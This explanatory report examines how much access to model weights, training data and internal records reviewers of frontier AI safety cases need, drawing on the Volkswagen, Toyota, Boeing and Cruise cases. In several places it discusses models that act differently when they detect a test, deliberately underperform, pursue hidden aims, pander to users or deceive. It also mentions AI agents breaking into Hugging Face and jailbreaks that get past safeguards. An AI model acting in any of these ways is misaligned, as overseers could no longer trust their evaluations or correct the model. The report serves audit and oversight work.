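# Regulator access to model weights, training data and internal documents in reviews of frontier AI safety cases

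## What a reviewer of a safety case may ask to see

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have to decide before each release whether the model is safe enough. The company holds almost all the evidence that could confirm or refute that judgement, including the model itself, its training data, test results and internal memos. A regulator or outside expert who wants to check the judgement needs access to some of this material, and the conclusions they can justify depend on how much they get.

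A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It gives others one way to check that judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rises have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

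Usually the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer assesses it, and a board or regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Running every recommended test is therefore not enough, because the developer must also explain why passing those tests means the risk is acceptable.

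Feakins and his co-authors, who come from the older engineering tradition, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for its safety. They complain that AI safety cases rest mostly on tests of a finished model. If they are right, a reviewer has good reason to ask how the model was developed as well as how it performs.

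### A safety case taken apart

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical AI assistant that could, without safeguards, give real help to a novice bent on large-scale harm. By "novice" they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Much shortened, the case looks like this:

- Top claim: with its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T.
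  - Sub-claim: the assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one known pathway.
  - Sub-claim: as long as the safeguards and the company's response policies hold, the risk from that pathway stays below T.
    - Sub-claim: the company's tests understate the strength of the safeguards, if they err at all.
      - Evidence: records of how long a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) needed to get harmful requests answered.
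  - Sub-claim: the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is on offer.

The company then estimates the added risk by entering the red team's times into a model of how long novices would persist before giving up.

A reviewer with an ordinary user account could repeat some of the red team's attacks, but this would leave most of the argument unchecked. The sub-claim about the tests holds only if the harmful requests resemble what real offenders would ask, the safeguards tested are no stronger than those deployed, the red team is more capable than the average novice, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To check the scoring, the reviewer would also need to query a version of the assistant without safeguards, which customers never see. Graders mark each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as that version's answer.

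Other safety cases argue that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these inability cases, which depend little on safeguards and almost entirely on elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do so that nobody mistakes a low score for low ability. Buhl and her co-authors sketch an inability case with the explicit objective of keeping the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

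To check claims about a model's conduct towards its own developer, a reviewer may need evidence from before the model's release. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so while in use inside the company, and that the company would notice reasoning of this kind. Tests of the released product directly address only one of the four. A reviewer would need training records to check the claim about training and logs to check the claim about internal use.

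### What the developer holds

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list nearly forty kinds of material that an auditor might consult. Those that matter most to a safety case are these:

- The deployed system, with its refusal training, its input and output filters and its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's conversation). After release, a reviewer can test it without asking anybody, though not see how it works.
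- The model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Whoever copies them can run the model.
- Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from various points during training. They can show when an ability or a bad habit first appeared.
- Pre-safeguard versions, without refusal training or output filters. A version trained to comply with any request also goes by the name "helpful-only model".
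- The training data, including the smaller sets of examples for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and records of what the company filtered out.
- Training code and logs. Records of computing use belong here too, since they can expose a training run that the company did not mention.
- Evaluation results, ideally with the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts behind them.
- Internal risk assessments, along with incident reports, board minutes, approval emails and decision logs. Interviews with staff can fill gaps in the paper record.

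Outsiders have seen little of this material. Brundage and his co-authors wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. Access to some items has since improved. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers.

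When reviewers get access matters as well as what they get access to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened well before there was a final checkpoint, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it.

### Kinds and levels of access

Most writers sort access into four kinds, using terms from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took some of them from software testing and introduced the others.

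Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program query another). Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or limited fine-tuning. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, logs, internal documents and staff. It is separate from the other three. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor with white-box access typically still does not see the training data.

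The boundaries between these categories are not settled. Casper and his co-authors count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while others place it under grey-box access. Brundage and his co-authors class custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models as outside-the-box access. They list training data as outside-the-box in one table but as part of white-box access in their glossary. A reviewer who asks for "grey-box access" may therefore get something quite different from what they had in mind, so it is safer to ask for items by name.

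*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed, then combines the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What the developer provides | A reviewer can | A reviewer cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and raw chain of thought; minimal information | Look for dangerous abilities with the filters switched off | Fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities |
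| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses; a detailed account of the company's own test methods | Fine-tune the model on examples of their choice | Search the activations for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output) and direct access to the filters; comprehensive information | Search the activations for such signs | Trace who approved a release and why, since minutes and staff interviews are not part of the level |

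AL1 can provide little information. A company may share only a bare assertion about its own test results, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. AL2 is supposed to provide "substantial" information, yet its entry for training data is the same as AL1's, because Charnock and his co-authors knew of no frontier company that had disclosed more. The minimum time is also the same at both levels, 20 business days, although the accompanying text describes longer windows for AL2. Even 20 days would improve on some past practice, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

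The levels are meant to specify the "appropriate" access that signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators. Charnock et al. read AL1 as the minimum under the Code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model. They acknowledge that the Code can be read differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds little consensus on how to run outside assessments, and names depth of access as a central difficulty.

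### Depth, custody and entitlement

Disputes about access are partly about depth, but often also about custody (who holds the material during the review) and entitlement (whether the reviewer has a right to the material or depends on the developer's consent). It helps to treat these questions separately, because answering one does little to answer the others.

A reviewer can examine a model in depth without holding a copy of its weights, which matters because companies reasonably worry that weights could leak. Casper et al. describe an arrangement they call "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They argue that the auditor can still fine-tune the model, study its internals and mount every kind of attack possible with full white-box access. Conversely, anyone can download an open-weight model and still know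 little about the data used to train it.

For METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Charnock et al. would classify this as black-box access, though a generous form of it. METR worked through an API, so it needed no copy of the weights. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had the right to approve the published account.

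Entitlement depends mostly on who the reviewer is:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government research body that also tests models, some of them before release, by agreement.
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers to demand documents and access.
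- Private evaluators, among them METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, work under contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see.

In late 2026, some of the deepest access given to outsiders rests on the developer's consent rather than on a firm right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, after the company had signed a pledge with other developers to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. At OpenAI they work in a secure on-site environment.

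A company that grants access voluntarily can also set its limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part of the pilot as a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of Apollo's findings should at least be able to learn what the team did not get to see.

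## How regulators missed faults in car and aircraft software

Regulators of cars and aircraft can keep a product off the market or force a recall, which most AI evaluators cannot do. They have still missed serious software faults. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that cheated the emissions test. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart. Engineers still disagree about whether Toyota's engine software ever made a car speed up by itself. The causes differ, and different kinds of access would have helped in each case.

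### Volkswagen and the emissions test

To get a new car approved, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory that the car meets emission limits. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn, and follows a standardised, public speed profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its Californian counterpart, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), could see the tailpipe emissions during the test and the manufacturer's application. American rules obliged carmakers to disclose devices that weaken emission controls in ordinary driving. Volkswagen did not disclose the ones in its cars, and the agencies did not routinely read engine software.

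Researchers discovered the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the testing. The contract was worth about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the university tested three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable measuring equipment and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on the dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

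The engineers delivered their report in May 2014. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) states that one Volkswagen had exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The tests did not identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall that December. CARB tested the repaired cars and found little improvement, and the two agencies then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the high emissions. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a "defeat device".

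Outside researchers later worked out how it operated. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analysed the firmware of the engine-control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. If temperatures and air pressure were within ordinary ranges when the engine started, the unit ran the car in the clean mode meant for tests. It then tracked the distance the car had travelled against the time it had been moving, and compared the result with up to ten pairs of curves, each marking the upper and lower limits of one or more test cycles. Once the result fell outside every pair, the car could not be on a known test, so the unit switched to settings that allowed more pollution. For some of the pairs, later versions also checked the steering wheel, because a car being tested on a dynamometer does not need to be steered.

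The device only had to avoid mistaking a test for normal driving. If it mistook normal driving for a test, the car ran cleaner on that trip. Contag and colleagues cite an earlier, cruder example from General Motors. Between 1991 and 1995, Cadillacs ran a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, because emissions tests at the time took place with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

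Access to the code would probably have exposed Volkswagen sooner, but only if the reader already suspected something. The function that detected the test was named "customer-specific acoustic condition", which sounds like a setting for engine noise. Bosch supplied the unit and its software, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants, so a reader could not tell from the code alone what a particular car would do. The most damning evidence was in those constants. When researchers plotted the curves they defined, several closely followed official test cycles, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that.

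Because the team knew what to look for, they could also automate the search. Their program found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 firmware images it examined. Much of their documentation came from websites for car-tuning enthusiasts, and although they checked key parts against the firmware, they could not be certain that it was authentic. The road tests had needed none of this material, because a portable meter was enough to answer the regulator's first question of whether the cars were as clean on the road as in the laboratory.

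### Toyota and two readings of the same code

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated drivers' reports that Toyota cars had surged forward unintentionally, often with brakes that seemed not to work. Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between accelerator pedal and throttle with electronics, beginning with the 2002 Camry. NHTSA had access to complaints, crashed cars, warranty claims and some crash-recorder data. It turned to NASA engineers to examine the electronics and software.

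NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes unrestricted access to the throttle system's design, drawings and source code. The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, at first in a Toyota facility in California, with an interpreter and a rough tool for translating Japanese. They concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. They used automated tools to look for common coding errors, modeled the throttle logic and tested their ideas on simulators and real vehicles.

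NASA's engineers found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration on its own, but NASA added that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The engineers described one way software might cause it, in which a fault in the main processor opened the throttle and the monitoring system failed to detect it. They searched the code for a path to such a fault and did not find one.

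A second group of engineers then spent much longer with the code. Michael Barr, an embedded-software specialist working for people suing Toyota, led a team of seven from January 2012 (*An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, 2013). They read the code in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements. Barr testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash that injured the driver and killed her passenger. In his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he called the software defective and said that it could cause unintended acceleration.

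| | NASA, 2010–11 | Barr and his team, 2012–13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working for | NHTSA | People suing Toyota |
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Vehicles | Mainly the 2005 four-cylinder Camry | Several models, from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Code of the separate monitor chip | Not provided, according to Barr | Reviewed |
| Hardware correction of memory errors | Counted as a safeguard | Missing from the main processor's memory |
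| Peak use of the stack, a small area of working memory | 41%, a figure that Barr says came from Toyota | 94% |

The last three rows account for much of the disagreement. A bug, or a stray electrical event that flips a single bit, can corrupt a program's memory and make it misbehave. NASA's engineers thought that the hardware would correct single-bit errors and that the software kept spare copies of the variables that controlled the throttle. Barr found no such hardware protection in the main processor, and no spare copy of the variable that set the target throttle angle. He also found that the stack was close to overflowing, which would overwrite the memory next to it. Barr was a paid expert for the side opposing Toyota in a lawsuit when he described what Toyota had told NASA, but NASA's own description of the car agrees with his account of what its engineers believed about error correction.

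Toyota's supplier Denso wrote the software for the monitor chip, which was supposed to catch failures of the main processor. A Toyota witness testified that the company did not receive that source code, so even unrestricted access to Toyota's files would not have included it.

Barr's explanation of the crash centred on "Task X", the court's name for one of the 24 tasks that the main processor ran at the same time. Task X translated the pedal position into a throttle command and also ran most of the fail-safes. A single flipped bit could stop it while another task kept driving the throttle motor. In one vehicle test with Task X stopped, the car accelerated from a cruise-control setting of 68 mph to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe activated for 30 seconds.

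That test showed that the failure was possible, but not that it had happened in Jean Bookout's Camry. Barr told the court that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the evidence. His explanation also required Task X to fail while her foot was already on the brake, because the monitor chip would cut the throttle if a driver first pressed the brake after the task had stopped. A driver who is braking has normally let the throttle close, so something must also have reopened it. Barr's answer was that one memory corruption could both stop the task and open the throttle. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' second software expert, pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while she braked.

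The jury found against Toyota in October 2013 and awarded $3 million. It had to decide only what was more likely than not, so its verdict does not settle the engineering question. NASA's engineers looked for a defect that would cause acceleration by itself and did not find one in four months. Barr's team showed that the safeguards had gaps and that a particular failure could get past them. Neither review established whether that failure ever happened on the road, or how often.

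Official accounts later dropped NASA's caution. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation announced that NASA and NHTSA had identified no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration, which was a fair summary. But in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015), NHTSA said the joint study had concluded that the low-speed incidents "were not associated with an electronic or software defect". The petitioner, whose wife had crashed a 2010 Corolla, had cited Barr's findings. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, a critical account of the decision, Barr says he tried to contact NHTSA's defects office about them and nobody there got in touch with him. NHTSA had other grounds for doubting the petition. It tested the Corolla, found that the brakes worked, and argued that there was no meaningful braking before the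 impact.

Even so, the car's records were incomplete enough for each side to explain them differently. The crash recorder received a new reading of the accelerator pedal only about every half second. It showed no press of the pedal in the last 2.8 seconds, but Toyota replied that the driver could have pressed it between readings, and NHTSA's own tests confirmed that this was possible. NASA had already observed that neither these cars nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before an incident. More access to source code would not have solved that problem, but a better recorder fitted before the crashes might have.

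### Boeing and the change that did not reach the right people

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the authority to ask Boeing for whatever it wanted on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not have to hide anything from a test. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

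In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when two different kinds of measurement both indicated a need for it. In 2016 Boeing extended the system to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The low-speed version could act on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

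The FAA did not check all of Boeing's work itself. American law lets it delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known about it.

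The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, identified other information that had stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the result, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. Staff noted in the minutes of a 2013 meeting that describing MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

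In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA group responsible for training to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the group agreed without knowing that the system had been expanded. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

An inspector with the MCAS code could have found the larger limit and the dependence on one sensor. But the FAA would have learned both without the code from an up-to-date safety assessment, sent to the certification engineers and the training group as soon as the design changed. Omitting the simulator result was more serious, because reading the code would not show how long a startled pilot takes to react.

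### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Sometimes the regulator needs only a complete record of one event. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. By the department's account, the staff did not mention the dragging and showed footage that ended with the first stop, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. The department then asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported that the company had meant to play the whole video but had trouble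 with its internet connection, and that its staff had decided not to describe what the video showed. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

To learn what had happened, the department needed its own copy of the video and the vehicle's logs, rather than a viewing over the company's connection. It did not need access to the driving software.

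### Four failures and their remedies

Lack of access explains only part of this record. Four distinct things went wrong, and fixing one would have done little about the others:

- Behaviour that changes under test. Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory because the manufacturer knew exactly what the test would be. Regulators can vary the test without warning, or measure the product in ordinary use.
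- No right to the code. The EPA and CARB approved cars without reading the engine software, and the code of Toyota's monitor chip belonged to a supplier. A legal power over the company that sells a product may have to extend to the companies that supply its parts.
- No skill to read it. NHTSA had to borrow engineers for Toyota's software, and even NASA's specialists had only four months and, if Barr is right, took some of the company's technical answers on trust. This calls for expert staff and enough time to check such answers.
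- Information split between offices. Some FAA staff knew about the change to MCAS while the engineers who needed to know did not, and the facts about Cruise's crash were common knowledge inside the company. Here the remedy is a duty to report particular changes and incidents to a named official, with the underlying records attached.

All four can occur in reviews of AI. For instance, models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, even if nobody programmed them to.

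The comparison with frontier AI is limited because reviewers cannot read model weights the way they read source code. Engineers can go through source code line by line, and government code centres depend on this when they inspect telecoms equipment. The work is slow, and the Toyota reviews show that capable people can miss things, but another expert can always check a disputed line. Model weights contain no line that specifies what the model will do when it detects a test. Contag and his co-authors recognised a government test cycle by plotting a few curves from Volkswagen's settings. Nobody can yet do the same with a frontier model's weights, and searches of its activations are still experimental as evidence for a safety case.

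Some of an AI product is ordinary software, including the filters around the model, the code that decides which version answers a request, and the logging system. If a company deliberately programmed its service to give evaluators a safer version, a reviewer might find the instruction there, much as Contag's team found Volkswagen's. A tendency that the model picked up in training would leave no such instruction, so the reviewer would have to rely more on training records and on tests of behaviour, which are the kind of evidence that Volkswagen faked.

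## Deciding how much access each safety claim needs

A portable exhaust meter was enough to show that Volkswagen's diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, while 18 months with Toyota's source code did not settle what had happened in one crash. How much access a reviewer needs depends on the claim under review. For an AI safety case, the reviewer can work it out claim by claim:

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could refute it.
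2. Ask what would make it false.
3. Find the least access that could reveal this.
4. Record what remains unchecked.

The claim "our safeguards work" is too vague to refute. A better claim is that a novice cannot get useful help with a specified task from the version on sale within a week of trying, which would be false if a novice found wording that got past the filters in that time. A reviewer can look for such wording by attacking the system, but needs the company's test requests and configuration records to check that the company's own tests were realistic and used the same filters as the version now on sale.

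Deeper access carries its own risks, which is why a review should look for the least access each claim needs. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. They recommend the computer security rule of least privilege, under which people get only the information their role requires. Even under this rule, checking some claims requires a great deal of information.

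Recording what remains unchecked stops readers from mistaking a partial check for a full one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can trace the prompts and logs, and the company that built the model can check whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to guess at the cause by experimenting on a substitute model, and should report the conclusion with less confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

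Here is the procedure applied to three common claims:

| Claim | What would make it false | Least access that could reveal this | What remains unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | It has the ability, but refusals, weak prompting or deliberate underperformance hid it | Queries to a pre-safeguard version, with its chain of thought; fine-tuning; the company's own test methods and results | Abilities that better tools or more effort would bring out; tasks that nobody tested |
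| The safeguards hold against misuse | An attacker gets harmful help at a cost that real offenders would pay | Permission to attack the deployed system; the ability to switch off each filter; filter settings and red-team records | Attacks that nobody has invented yet; later changes to the filters |
| The model does not pursue hidden aims | It behaves well when it detects a test and differently elsewhere, or training rewarded an aim that the company did not intend | Queries with control over the format of the conversation; training data and logs; records of internal use; activations, if the reviewer has tools that can interpret them | Aims that no test triggered and that left no recognisable trace |

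The ability to switch off filters matters because safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) on the main model without the filters used in deployment, so the results describe only one layer. If a reviewer could test only the finished product, a strong filter could hide a model that would comply with almost anything.

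### What queries alone can establish

Suppose a reviewer sends a model 3,000 independent queries, drawn from the same mix of requests as ordinary use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.001, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries.

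A failure rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a chatbot's spelling mistakes, but it still allows a million failures in a billion uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion, the reviewer would need about three billion queries without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds 0.1% of the time, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for repeated attempts by passing the model at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the simple calculation underestimates their chance of success.

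Some kinds of access reduce the amount of testing needed. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers an auditor who checks a statistic about a model with the owner's help. Its black-box protocol needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, where g is the size of the discrepancy the auditor wants to catch. If the auditor can choose the random numbers that generate the test cases, the number of samples falls to the order of 1/g. For a discrepancy of 1%, ignoring constant factors, the auditor would need 100 samples instead of 10,000.

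All of these figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Such awareness does not prove that a model would behave worse outside tests, but a model that behaved well only during tests could pass 3,000 queries, or any larger number, whatever its failure rate in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a system adapts to being evaluated, passing a finite behavioural test does not identify its underlying aims. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

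The bound also applies only to the version tested. According to a theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), two models that answer every possible query identically can still differ internally in ways that make one of them misbehave after a harmless-looking update.

### The argument against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues made their argument in 2024, the known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access. Some in the industry thought this was enough. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

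Casper et al. replied that queries can prove a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. They also argued that auditors with only black-box access search inefficiently, because they have to find by trial and error what gradients would show them: which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found by gradient search on an open model.

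Their example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, shows what access to activations might add. An auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to users' politics can compare its replies to conservatives and liberals, but an untested question might still reveal the bias. If the model's activations contained no trace of the user's politics, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that it could not pander in this way. However, a classifier may fail to find a trace only because the classifier is weak.

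"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" separately argues for outside-the-box access, meaning information about how a model was developed and tested. Knowing how the company tested the model lets an auditor concentrate on what the company missed, and training data can reveal where a problem came from. Outside researchers had already found child-abuse material that earlier users of popular training datasets had overlooked.

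"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access "allow for substantially more scrutiny" than black-box access alone. It is hard to dispute that this access makes more techniques possible, but how much each extra piece of access improves an actual audit is less clear, and in 2024 there was little systematic measurement of that.

### Measuring what access adds

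In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much access an audit needs. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to take whatever the auditor can see and return a verdict. They then varied access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of parameters in the probe) together. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output.

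They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. An auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another where a curve slopes, but adding more of a resource does not help where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

Access mattered least in the fairness task, where the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 4 to 100 queries at a time. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them can calculate it.

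The second task was to detect a dishonest developer. Given a query and a response, the probe predicted whether the response belonged to that query or the developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. The substitutes were plausible but reversed the model's prediction. Here the team used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the probes by AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

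Probes given only the model's prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with all of these, the probes reached only about 0.7. More queries helped up to around 100 per model, but mainly when the probes had access to the model's internals.

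For lie detection, the target models were four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes learned from transcripts in which the models had either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. Seeing one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Access and data worked best together:

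| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to AUROC. These figures are averages, and results varied by model. From the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and for Mistral more data could compensate for missing layers.

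The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying knowledge it has. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the probes on Llama and Mistral scored near chance. More data slightly lowered the average score once the probes could see hidden layers, and more access lowered scores for some kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie. The drop is a problem for reviewers looking for hidden aims, because they are unlikely to have labelled examples of the deception in question.

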